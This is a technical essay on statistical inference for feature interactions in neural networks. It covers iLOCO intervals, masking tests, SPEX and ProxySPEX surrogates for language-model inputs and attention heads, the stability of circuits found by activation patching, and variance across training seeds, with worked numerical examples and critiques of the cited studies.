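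The experiment used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activity out of 32,768 in one layer. He did not use the labels to choose them, so the choice did not favour features that happened to match the labels. He generated knockoffs from a normal distribution with the estimated covariances, fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to features and knockoffs together, and defined W as the difference in absolute coefficients between each feature and its knockoff. The filter selected 129 features at a target false discovery rate of 0.1.

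The normal distribution fits these features poorly. One selected feature was active on only 5.2% of the inputs, whereas a normal knockoff is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the feature with its knockoff would change the joint distribution, so the exact guarantee does not apply. The experiment also used a single random seed, and the reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences.

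Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the examined features carry no relevant signal, but failing to select a feature does not show that it is irrelevant. Some unselected features may have effects too weak to detect, or share their information with other features. He also interprets strongly negative values of W as signs of misleading features. But under the null hypothesis, negative values are as likely as positive ones of the same size, and the filter uses them to estimate how many of the selected features are false discoveries.

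He reports that the selected features' average W is 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest, and he cites this as evidence of a clear separation. But he selected those features for their high W, so some separation is inevitable even in pure noise.

The experiment tests each feature separately, not interactions between features. Its logistic regression is additive on the log-odds scale, so it has no pairwise terms to score. The 512 features form 130,816 pairs, and testing them with Diamond would require a model that can represent interactions, as well as knockoffs that reproduce how often the features are zero together.

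## Confidence intervals for what an interaction adds to prediction

A network may contain a clear interaction between drugs A and B that hardly improves its predictions, because few patients take both. A hospital therefore can't tell from a list of interacting pairs, such as the one Diamond reports, how much each pair matters for prediction. To measure the improvement, an analyst can compare the errors that models with and without the interaction make on new patients, and put a confidence interval around the difference.

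### From one feature to two

Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which Lei and others proposed in 2018, does this for a single feature. The analyst trains a model on all the features, trains it again without feature j, and tests both on new data:

Δⱼ = (average error without j) − (average error with all features)

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, extend the idea to pairs. They also train a model without both j and k, call the resulting increase in error Δⱼₖ, and define

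iLOCOⱼₖ = Δⱼ + Δₖ − Δⱼₖ

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published *iLOCO* (2026) a year later. The results below are those of the February 2025 preprint.

Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise with variance 1, and the features are independent standard normal variables.

| Features available | Best prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | 1 |
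| Only x₁ | x₁ | 3 |
| Only x₂ | x₂ | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 4 |

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 2, Δ₁₂ is 3, and iLOCO is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, the variance of the product. A model needs both features to predict the product, so removing either one loses all of it. The sum Δ₁ + Δ₂ therefore counts the product twice and each main effect once. Subtracting Δ₁₂, which counts all three terms once, cancels the main effects and leaves one copy of the product.

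With independent features and squared error, iLOCO equals the variance of the pair's component in the functional ANOVA plus the variances of all higher-order components that contain both features. Little and colleagues mention only the pair's own component. In a talk three months later, *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Allen (2025) includes all terms that contain the pair. The higher-order components matter for x₁x₂x₃, where the pair x₁ and x₂ has an iLOCO of 1 although the function has no two-way component.

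For classification, Little and colleagues define error as 1 minus the predicted probability. If this means the probability of the class that occurred, iLOCO for a yes/no outcome is twice the variance of the same components on the probability scale. Two drugs whose effects add in log-odds would then have a small positive score.

### Intervals from data splitting

The first estimator trains four models on one part of the data: with all features, without j, without k, and without both. For each row i in the other part, the analyst computes

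(error without j) + (error without k) − (error without both) − (error with all features)

The average of these values estimates iLOCO. A 90% interval is the average plus or minus 1.645 s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the values and N is the number of test rows.

The interval estimates the iLOCO of these four trained models over all possible new data. Little and colleagues prove that its coverage approaches the stated level as the test part grows, if the rows are independent and extreme values do not dominate the scores (a bounded third moment). The models can be of any kind and need not be accurate.

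The guarantee does not cover what another training run would give. Four networks trained separately differ by chance, and with enough test rows the interval will exclude zero because of those differences alone. Horel and Giesecke (2019) saw this with single features in *Computationally Efficient Feature Significance and Importance for Machine Learning Models*. They trained a network on 100,000 simulated rows in which two of seven features had no influence on the outcome. The 95% LOCO intervals for those two features were 0.020 to 0.025 and 0.004 to 0.008, so both appeared significant.

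Splitting also requires many training runs. Scoring every pair takes 56 models for 10 features and 125,251 for 500.

### Intervals from minipatches

The second estimator trains thousands of small models, each on a random subset of rows and columns called a minipatch. The main simulations used 10,000 minipatches, each with 100 of the 500 rows and two of the ten columns. The analyst predicts the outcome for row i without features j and k by averaging the models trained without that row or either of those columns, which are about half of the total. The other three predictions come from the same collection of models, so testing a pair requires no further training, and every row can serve as a test row.

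The target is now the iLOCO of the whole ensemble, trained on all the data. This estimator cannot give an interval for a single network that a hospital already runs.

Because the small models share data, the scores of different rows are dependent, and the coverage theorem needs more conditions:

- A change in a prediction changes the error by at most a fixed multiple. Absolute error meets this condition, but squared error does not unless outcomes and predictions are bounded.
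- The predictions of any two small models differ by at most a fixed amount.
- Each minipatch leaves out at least a fixed share of the rows and columns, and its number of rows grows more slowly than √N, where N is the total number of rows.
- The number of minipatches grows faster than N log N.

The simulations violate the third condition, because each minipatch contains 20% of the rows no matter how large N is. The condition also becomes stricter when the scores barely vary, as happens for features that the models ignore. For single features, Allen lists a "variance barrier" that deals with this problem, and also lists alternative assumptions that allow minipatches of any size.

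Even when a function is additive, its ensemble score is not zero. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, with independent features and no noise, and each small model predicts as well as possible from two of the ten columns. Each column is in 20% of the minipatches, so the ensemble predicts 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂, with a squared error of 1.28. Two in nine of the minipatches without x₁ contain x₂, so the error without x₁ is 1.605. The error is the same without x₂, and it is 2 without either. The score is 1.605 + 1.605 − 2 − 1.28 = −0.07. For two irrelevant columns, the same calculation gives about +0.015. An interval can therefore cover the correct value and still exclude zero when no features interact. The distortion shrinks as the number of columns grows.

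### Detection, coverage and running time

Little and colleagues simulated 500 rows of ten independent features, five of which had main effects. They varied the strength of an interaction between x₁ and x₂ and recorded how often, in 20 repetitions, that pair scored highest of all 45 pairs. The models were kernel regressions, random forests and small neural networks. Both versions of iLOCO found the pair more often than the H-statistic, Faith-Shap (a Shapley-based score) and iterative forests (a method specific to random forests). This held whether or not other pairs also interacted.

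A third scenario had a three-way interaction among x₁, x₂ and x₃ instead, and the pair x₁ and x₂ counted as having no interaction. The minipatch version, the H-statistic and iterative forests almost never ranked this pair first, but the splitting version and Faith-Shap did about 25% of the time. Little and colleagues suspect that splitting made the estimates unstable.

A simpler explanation is that iLOCO, by definition, counts the three-way term towards all three pairs among x₁, x₂ and x₃. When that term is strong, each pair should therefore come first about a third of the time. The minipatch version avoided this, probably because a model with two columns cannot represent a three-way interaction. Larger minipatches might well give the same result as splitting.

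To check coverage, they computed 90% intervals in 50 repetitions and compared them with a target estimated from 10,000 test points. For a pair without an interaction, the minipatch intervals covered the target slightly more than 90% of the time, and the splitting intervals reached 90% once the sample was large enough. The results were similar for an interacting pair. With only 50 repetitions, an observed coverage of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the true coverage could be as low as 82%.

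The minipatch version is clearly faster for large datasets. The times below are for all pairs, and every method except iterative forests used kernel regression. Both iLOCO versions ran 11 processes in parallel.

| Method | 250 rows, 10 features | 500 rows, 20 features | 10,000 rows, 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-statistic | 285 s | 27 hours | Over 6 days |
| Faith-Shap | 70 s | 20 hours | Over 6 days |
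| Iterative forests | 14 s | 18 s | 77 s |
| iLOCO, splitting | 17 s | 145 s | 91 minutes |
| iLOCO, minipatches | 24 s | 27 s | 194 s |

Little and colleagues applied the minipatch version to ratings of 15,972 cocktails made from a set of 200 ingredients, and showed intervals for 40 of the 19,900 possible ingredient pairs. These are ordinary 90% intervals, so a firm claim about any one of the 40 pairs would need a correction for having searched many pairs.

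### Correlated features

Suppose two features are near-copies of each other and both matter. Removing one hardly increases prediction error, because the other replaces it, but removing both increases it a lot. So Δⱼ and Δₖ are close to zero, Δⱼₖ is large, and iLOCO is negative. Little and colleagues propose using negative values to find important features that LOCO misses. In simulations with an additive outcome and a correlation of 0.3 or 0.9, iLOCO consistently found the correlated pair, while LOCO often failed to. Allen goes further and interprets a negative value as a sign that two features are important and correlated "but don't interact".

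That reading fails when correlation and interaction occur together. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with standard normal features, correlation ρ and squared error, the score of the best possible models is

−2ρ(1 + ρ) + (1 − 3ρ²)

The first part comes from the main effects and the second from the product. Without the product, only the first part remains.

| Correlation | iLOCO for x₁ + x₂ | iLOCO for x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ |
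|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | −3.42 | −4.85 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the score is almost zero although the features interact. Above about 0.58, the interaction makes the score more negative, because either feature alone can then predict much of the product. At a correlation of −0.5, even an additive function has a positive score, because the two features partly cancel and a model that loses one of them predicts badly. The same happens when two positively correlated features have opposite effects, for example when doctors often prescribe a drug that raises the risk of bleeding together with one that lowers it.

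One of the reported interactions may have arisen this way. In data on 1,728 cars, Little and colleagues list "4 doors & 5+ doors" among the most important interactions. These are two yes/no columns for a single feature, and no car can have "yes" in both, so the four-cell contrast is undefined. Suppose two-door cars are the reference category, the three types are equally common, and cars with four or more doors are rated 1 point higher. Removing either column merges its cars with the two-door cars and raises the squared error by 1/6. Removing both raises it by 2/9. The score is 1/6 + 1/6 − 2/9 = 1/9, which is positive even though there is no interaction. Removing all columns of a categorical feature together prevents this.

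With correlated features, the comparison of a GAM with and without the pairwise term is safer, because both features stay in every model.

### Masking features without retraining

Horel and Giesecke avoid retraining by replacing feature values with constants in an already trained network. Their test therefore concerns that network and uses observed outcomes from a separate test set. Only the 2019 version covers interactions.

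It starts with every feature set to zero, which is the mean after the usual rescaling, and then restores the real values of one feature at a time. For each test row, the analyst computes

(1 − β) × (error with all features masked) − (error with only feature j restored)

The small discount β makes it harder for useless features to pass the test. Horel and Giesecke choose β by running the test on networks with random weights and raising β until few features appear significant.

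A sign test then checks whether the median of these differences is above zero. If the median is zero, each difference is positive with probability ½, so the number of positive differences follows a binomial distribution. With 60 positive differences in 100 rows, the one-sided p-value is 0.028. The same distribution gives a confidence interval for the median that is valid at any sample size.

For each feature j that does not pass alone, the second-order test restores j together with another feature k. If k has already passed, the test compares restoring k alone with restoring both features. Otherwise, it compares restoring neither with restoring both. In a simulation with the outcome 3 + 4x₁ + x₁x₂ + 3x₃² + 2x₄x₅ plus a little noise, the test found exactly the two interacting pairs. The 95% intervals were 0.004 to 0.016 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.035 to 0.060 for x₄ and x₅.

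These intervals measure what the restored features add to prediction, which can include main effects. Suppose β is 1%, and two features with purely additive effects each reduce the error by 0.8%. Neither passes alone, but together they reduce the error by about 1.6% and pass as a pair. Restoring the features separately and subtracting their contributions, as iLOCO does, would avoid mistaking additive effects for an interaction when the features are independent. The intervals may also miss an interaction that helps only a tenth of patients, because it may leave the median unchanged.

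The successor to this method is AICO (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026, version of 31 July). By default, AICO masks one feature and leaves the others at their real values. It replaces a continuous feature with its training mean and a yes/no feature with the opposite value. The sign test uses a randomised decision in borderline cases, so its error rate is exactly 5% when the true median is zero.

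In each of ten simulated experiments with 500,000 test rows, AICO flagged all 12 relevant features and none of the seven irrelevant ones. At the 5% level, LOCO also found all the relevant features but flagged irrelevant ones twice in 70 tests. Giesecke and colleagues also tried starting with everything masked, as in the 2019 method, but the test then more often missed features involved in interactions.

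AICO tests one feature at a time. It can show that x₄ improves predictions, but if part of that improvement comes from an interaction, it does not identify the other feature. Giesecke and colleagues note that the framework extends to sets of features and could be used to explore higher-order effects. Masking two features together would measure their total contribution, which includes both main effects as well as any interaction.

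### The claim to be first

Statistical inference for feature interactions predates iLOCO, so Little and colleagues' description of it as the first inferential approach to detecting them is too broad. Friedman and Popescu published a null distribution for the H-statistic when they introduced it in 2008, although Allen lists it among earlier methods that offer no statistical inference. Selective regression tests have provided p-values for products of features since 2015. Horel and Giesecke come closest to iLOCO, because their 2019 intervals for pairs of features work with any trained model and assume no particular distribution of the data. The preprint of *iLOCO* does not cite them.

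A narrower, more defensible claim is that none of these earlier methods gives a confidence interval for the difference between two features' separate and joint contributions to accuracy without restricting the type of model or requiring a model of the data. That difference measures an interaction only when the features are close to independent.

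## Interactions among words and components in language models

When the features are the words of a text, the analyst can easily make them vary independently by removing words at random. The features may also be sentences, or components inside a language model such as attention heads, which carry information between word positions. Each feature is either present or absent, so a pairwise interaction is again a four-cell contrast. But a text with n words or sentences to remove has 2ⁿ versions, and nearly all of them are unlike anything a person would write.

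### Masking as an intervention

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Words are removed by masking, which replaces them with a placeholder token. Suppose a model's log-odds that the sentence is positive are 2 for the full sentence, −1 without "never", 0 without "fails" and 1 without either. The contrast is 2 − (−1) − 0 + 1 = 4. The word "fails" lowers the score by itself but raises it after "never", so no change of scale can remove the interaction.

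Changing the units of analysis can remove an interaction between words. If the analyst treats "never fails" as a single unit instead of two words, its effect is a main effect. An analyst who claims that parts of a text interact therefore has to specify the units as well as the scale.

A claim that words interact also has to specify which output they affect. For a classifier, Kang and colleagues use the log-odds of a class. For generated text, they measure the probability the model assigns to its original answer when given the masked text. In both cases, the result describes one model's behavior on one text.

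The choice of placeholder also matters. Kang and colleagues replace words with a token for unknown words, and blur the hidden parts of images. A placeholder still indicates that something is missing, and the model may predict what it was. Deleting the word or substituting a neutral one could give a different contrast, so important results are worth repeating with another replacement.

Most methods mask each unit with probability ½. In a text of 100 words, about 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60 words. Texts with so many gaps are probably rare in training data, and the model's response to them may have little to do with how it processes ordinary text. Partial dependence can also rely on inputs unlike the training data.

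In return, random masking makes the mathematics simple. Any function of n present-or-absent units has the exact expansion

f(m) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^(number of units in T that mask m keeps)

with one coefficient F(T) for every set of units T. This is the Fourier transform of f. When all masks are equally likely, it is also the functional ANOVA: sets of one unit give the main effects and larger sets give the interactions. For a pair, 4F(T) is the four-cell contrast averaged over all ways of masking the other units. The variance of the output is the sum of F(T)² over all non-empty sets. A unit with two states has no curve to misfit, so everything that the best additive surrogate misses is interaction.

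### SPEX: finding a few large coefficients

A text of 300 words has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples, too many to estimate one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves few units. Recent work supports the first assumption. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's output on every masked version of an input. Checking every version is practical only for inputs with few units. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that most interactions are close to zero.

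SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups, and the analyst can compute the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. To identify it, the analyst flips a chosen set of units in every mask, masking those that were kept and keeping those that were masked. A coefficient changes sign if the flip affects an odd number of its units. The analyst can therefore identify its units from the pattern of sign changes over many flips, as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the groups again.

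For a 300-word text, Kang and colleagues used three groupings and 46 versions of each (the original and 45 flips), for a total of 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 queries to the model. They measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per text. The table compares SPEX with the better of two additive surrogates. They used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for the film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the questions.

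| Task and units | Units per text | Queries | R², additive | R², SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, words | 64–127 | 27,648–31,488 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | About 43,000 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Questions on a paragraph, words | 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Questions on a paragraph, words | 256–511 | 35,328–39,168 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
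| Questions on several articles, sentences | 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Questions on several articles, sentences | 64–127 | 27,648–31,488 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The additive surrogates leave 16% to 71% of the variance unexplained, which is good evidence that these models contain interactions, at least on heavily masked text. The results for the shortest texts provide little evidence about SPEX itself, because a text of 14 units has only 16,384 masked versions, and running all of them would take fewer queries than SPEX uses.

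Most of SPEX's improvement over an additive surrogate may come from pairwise interactions. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, an additive surrogate scored 0.68, a surrogate with all pairs 0.90, and SPEX 0.93. For articles of 32 to 63 sentences, the surrogate with all pairs scored slightly higher than SPEX, at 0.59 against 0.57. SPEX is most useful for longer texts, where fitting every pair takes too much computation.

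### Tree-based surrogates

Tens of thousands of queries for a single text are expensive with a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reduce the number about tenfold. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks of the text.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the output from the mask.
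3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two tests.
4. If cross-validation shows an improvement, re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the same masks.

The experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks, or roughly 4,900 to 19,700 for 300 words. On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX fitted about 15% to 25% better than a lasso without interactions. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving but the lasso stopped, as one would expect of a surrogate that cannot represent interactions. Including the time to run the model, ProxySPEX reached the same fit as SPEX about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

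Trees work well here because large interactions usually come with large lower-order ones among the same units. Butler and colleagues took the sets of units for which SPEX had found large coefficients in film reviews and image captions, and removed one unit at a time from each set. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had large coefficients.

The method works less well when interactions occur without lower-order effects. Suppose the output depends only on whether an odd or even number of five particular words are present. No single word has any effect on average, so splitting first on one of the five does not improve a tree's fit. In simulations with ten random groups of five units and no lower-order effects, the trees fitted poorly.

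Like any surrogate, the trees have their own interactions, which may differ from the model's. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, correct for this with a method called ProxySHAP. It estimates Shapley interaction indices and related averages of contrasts, all of which satisfy

interaction in the model = interaction in the surrogate + interaction in (model − surrogate)

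ProxySHAP computes the first term on the right exactly from the trees and estimates the second from the surrogate's errors on the sampled masks. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX with both few and many queries.

The correction can also make the estimate worse. With n units and m masks, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to n/m for pairs and n²/m for triples. For 300 units and 10,000 masks, these ratios are 0.03 and 9. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 units, or when m is much larger than n for pairs or n² for triples. For a long text, the analyst usually has to rely on the surrogate's own interactions.

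### A good fit can contain false interactions

Kang, Butler and their colleagues measure how well a surrogate predicts the output for new masks, but they do not report how many of its interactions are false. The two errors are related, because the squared errors of all the coefficients add up to (1 − R²) times the variance of the output.

For the longest reviews, R² is 0.71, so if the variance is 1, the squared errors add up to 0.29. A pair with a coefficient of 0.1 has an average contrast of 0.4 and contributes 0.01 to the variance. The surrogate could therefore contain 29 such interactions that are absent from the model and still reach an R² of 0.71. Only a coefficient whose square exceeds 0.29 is certain to be real. This is the worst case. Much of the shortfall probably comes from small interactions that the surrogate leaves out, but R² does not show how much comes from each source.

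Kang and colleagues come closest to checking the interactions themselves. They used questions for which people had marked the sentences needed to answer, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two other interaction methods. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. This is encouraging, but a model may not need the same sentences as a person. If it answers from memory or from one sentence, a correct account of its interactions would look like an error.

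An analyst can check a reported pair directly by drawing 400 new random masks for the other units, running all four combinations of the pair with each mask, and averaging the contrasts. If the contrasts have a standard deviation of 1, these 1,600 queries give a 95% interval of about ±0.10.

Four more queries give the contrast in the original text, with every other word in place. This contrast may differ from the average over random masks, even in sign, and it will usually matter more to a reader who wants to know why the model gave this answer to this text.

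### Attention heads as features

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero, and rescaled the outputs of the remaining heads. They then measured the share of 120 multiple-choice history questions the model answered correctly. They fitted the surrogate to results from 5,000 random subsets of heads and used it to choose which heads to keep.

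They repeated this for early, middle and late layers. On 111 other questions, models that kept the heads chosen by ProxySPEX were more accurate than models that kept those chosen by the lasso or the best of 5,000 random subsets. An accuracy of 65% on 111 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The share of the surrogate's variance due to interactions was much higher in late layers, especially for heads in the same layer.

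Accuracy is a poor scale for that last comparison because it has a floor. Suppose the intact model answers 65% of the questions correctly, and removing either of two heads lowers this to 35%. If the effects were additive, removing both would lower it to 5%, but a model that guesses among four options gets about 25%. The contrast is then 65 − 35 − 35 + 25 = 20 points, even if the two heads do not interact. The late layers may well contain more interactions, but repeating the analysis with the log-odds of the correct answer would make a stronger case.

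### Circuits

Researchers often describe components that work together as a circuit, a small part of the model that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. They look for circuits with activation patching. They run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information, then copy one component's activation from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. ACDC automates this search by testing connections one at a time and removing those that have little effect when patched.

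A circuit is a claim about several components together, but a search for one usually changes one connection at a time. Suppose heads A and B carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, as in the earlier example of two redundant parts. Removing A alone changes nothing, so a search that starts with A discards it and then keeps B, which the model now needs. Starting with B leaves A in the circuit instead. The two circuits share no heads, yet each reproduces the behaviour perfectly. The four-cell contrast, which is again −1, reveals the redundancy that both searches miss. Unstable circuits can therefore be a sign of an interaction.

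In 2024, Shi and others introduced hypothesis tests for circuits. Such tests can check whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it produces the behaviour alone, and whether it is necessary, meaning that the model fails without it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both properties. In the example with two heads, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B produces the behaviour when A is removed. A circuit that fails a test of necessity may therefore be a correct but incomplete account of a model with redundant components.

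The tests by Shi and others apply to a fixed circuit, so they don't show whether the same search on other prompts would find it again. The researcher also has to test the circuit on new prompts, as after any search.

### How much circuits vary within one model

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. The paper scores each connection by how much the output changes after patching, and uses the sample to estimate the average score over all prompts and corruptions of a given kind. A selection rule, such as a cut-off, then uses these estimates to choose which connections form the circuit.

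They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on three standard tasks: completing a sentence with the right person's name, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than a given one. To measure sampling variation, they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets and repeated the whole search on each. In other experiments they paraphrased the prompts, changed the strength of the corruption, or changed settings such as taking the median instead of the mean.

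They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. They also measured how often each circuit's prediction differed from the full model's.

Méloux and colleagues report substantial instability at every stage. Even the exact scores they computed for GPT-2 small on the name task varied widely between prompts. The faster gradient-based approximations that most researchers use added further error. Nearly every change to the data or settings produced very different circuits.

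Averaging over more prompts gives a more precise estimate of a connection's effect, even if the connection matters for some sentences and not for others. But when a cut-off decides which connections enter the circuit, the selection can be unreliable for connections whose average effect is close to it. Suppose a connection has an average effect of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 5 between prompts, and enters the circuit if its estimated average exceeds 1. It enters in 66% of datasets of 100 prompts and in practically all datasets of 10,000. A connection whose true average is exactly 1 enters half the time, however many prompts there are. If every connection had a true average of exactly 1 and their estimates varied independently, the circuits from two datasets would have a Jaccard index of about 1/3.

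Méloux and colleagues recommend routine resampling and stability measures. Resampling shows which parts of a circuit are stable, but testing a claim about a pair of components still requires removing them separately and together. Counting how often the two appear in the same circuit can miss their joint role. In the example of the redundant heads, A and B would never appear together, although both supply the information.

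### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences between circuits reflect different computations. Each model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, so the correct continuation of A B C D … A B C is D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control that sampled tokens according to their frequency. For each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

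The circuits for copying tokens differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. However, connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activations between bands also indicated that the representations were interchangeable. Even within one band, repeated searches produced different circuits with the same function. Comparing connections alone could therefore lead a researcher to conclude mistakenly that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

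A failure to find a difference is convincing only if the test could have found one. The transfer test had 80% power to detect a circuit's accuracy advantage in its own band only if that advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. Their method detected the difference in the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. The two rules are very different, so the control shows that the method can detect large differences. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern as the copying task. The experiments did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

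When evaluating a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the search selected at least one of them. This can make the selected connections look more effective than they are. It raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Claims about particular connections therefore need to be tested with the unselected ones removed.

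Together, the two studies suggest that the list of connections is much less certain than the behaviour it reproduces. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This gives a more stable list, but if two routes are redundant, it could discard both.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about a model's internals should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports the claim. For activation patching, they list three:

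- **Circuit completeness:** the components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** patching does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the measured output captures the behaviour in question.

They propose that a paper should say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions. They also propose that the paper should test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. A high faithfulness score is not enough, because a circuit can reproduce the behaviour without being the mechanism the model normally uses.

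Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed the assumptions in part. They also cite a second audit, in which none of 30 papers had such a section. But its coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The first audit is better evidence, though one person coded it and the papers were not a random sample.

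Lin and Liu answer the objections that the field is engineering rather than causal science, that formal requirements are premature, and that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. A stronger objection is that a network differs from the economic data for which researchers developed these rules. An economist cannot observe the same worker both with and without a training course and must make assumptions about the missing outcome, whereas a researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without a head. As Méloux and colleagues note, a component's effect is identifiable for a fixed input and corruption, and the researcher can compute it exactly.

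A claim about the effect of an intervention, such as "switching off both heads lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 2 more than the sum of their separate effects", needs a description of the intervention, the prompts and the scale, but no further assumption about mechanisms. "The model uses these two heads to find the answer" is also a claim about the mechanism. Lin and Liu cite a 2024 study by Makelov and others in which patching the supposedly correct direction in a model's activations changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. This left the explanation in doubt, although the measured effect was real.

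The assumptions matter even more when the units are themselves estimated, as sparse autoencoder features are. Lin and Liu cite Leask and others, who found that a smaller autoencoder lacked about a third of the features in a larger one trained on the same data. Two features that interact in the smaller autoencoder may correspond to a single feature in the larger one, just as "never" and "fails" interact when treated as separate words but have a main effect when treated as one phrase.

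## Checking whether an interaction survives retraining

Resampling the prompts can change the circuit that a researcher finds in a language model, but retraining changes the model itself. Training starts from random weights, presents the data in random order and often uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. The seed, a number that starts the random number generator, determines these choices. Two networks trained on the same patients with different seeds may predict equally well even though drugs A and B interact in only one of them.

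### One network and ten networks

Suppose a network's average contrast for drugs A and B is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.005 over 10,000 test inputs. The z-score is 10, so this network almost certainly contains the interaction. The analyst then trains ten more networks on the same data with different seeds. Their contrasts average 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The standard error of the average is 0.04/√10, or about 0.0126, which gives

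t = 0.03 / 0.0126 ≈ 2.4

With nine degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.04, and the 95% interval runs from 0.001 to 0.059.

More test inputs would hardly change this result. Sampling inputs contributes 0.005², or 0.000025, to a total variance of 0.0016, which is about 1.6%. Unlimited inputs would remove that share and leave t at about 2.4. The analyst would need about 64 networks to narrow the interval to ±0.01.

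The z-test on a single network can be badly misleading about the training procedure. Suppose the interaction averaged zero across networks trained this way, but varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.04. About 81% of the networks would have a contrast more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because the standard error of 0.005 includes only the variation due to inputs.

The p-value of 0.04 supports a claim only about the average network. If the contrasts follow a normal distribution with the estimated mean and spread, about 23% of networks trained this way have a negative contrast. The estimate of the spread is rough, since the results from ten networks are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.028 to 0.073.

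This t-test requires a score that can be negative, such as the contrast. The H-statistic and the NID score are never negative, so they need to be compared with a null distribution instead. The average should also exclude the network in which the analyst first found the pair, because the search probably inflated the pair's score in that network.

### Pseudoreplication

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit, such as the five records per patient in the earlier example, as if they came from separate units. For a claim about a training procedure, the unit is a trained network, so 10,000 inputs to one network provide a single observation. Pooling inputs across several networks and treating them as independent is also pseudoreplication. In the ten-network example, treating all 100,000 contrasts as independent would give a z-score of about 19. The analyst should average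 the contrasts within each network and then analyse the ten averages.

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compares two methods on networks that estimate where a person is looking, and reports a conflict of this kind. With three seeds, the interval from resampling images excluded zero at one setting, but a test across seeds found no clear difference between the methods. Training more networks resolved the conflict. With five seeds, the image-based interval included zero (−0.010° to 0.139°), and the method that had seemed better did better on only two of the five networks. At another setting, the interval across seeds was about six times as wide as the interval across images.

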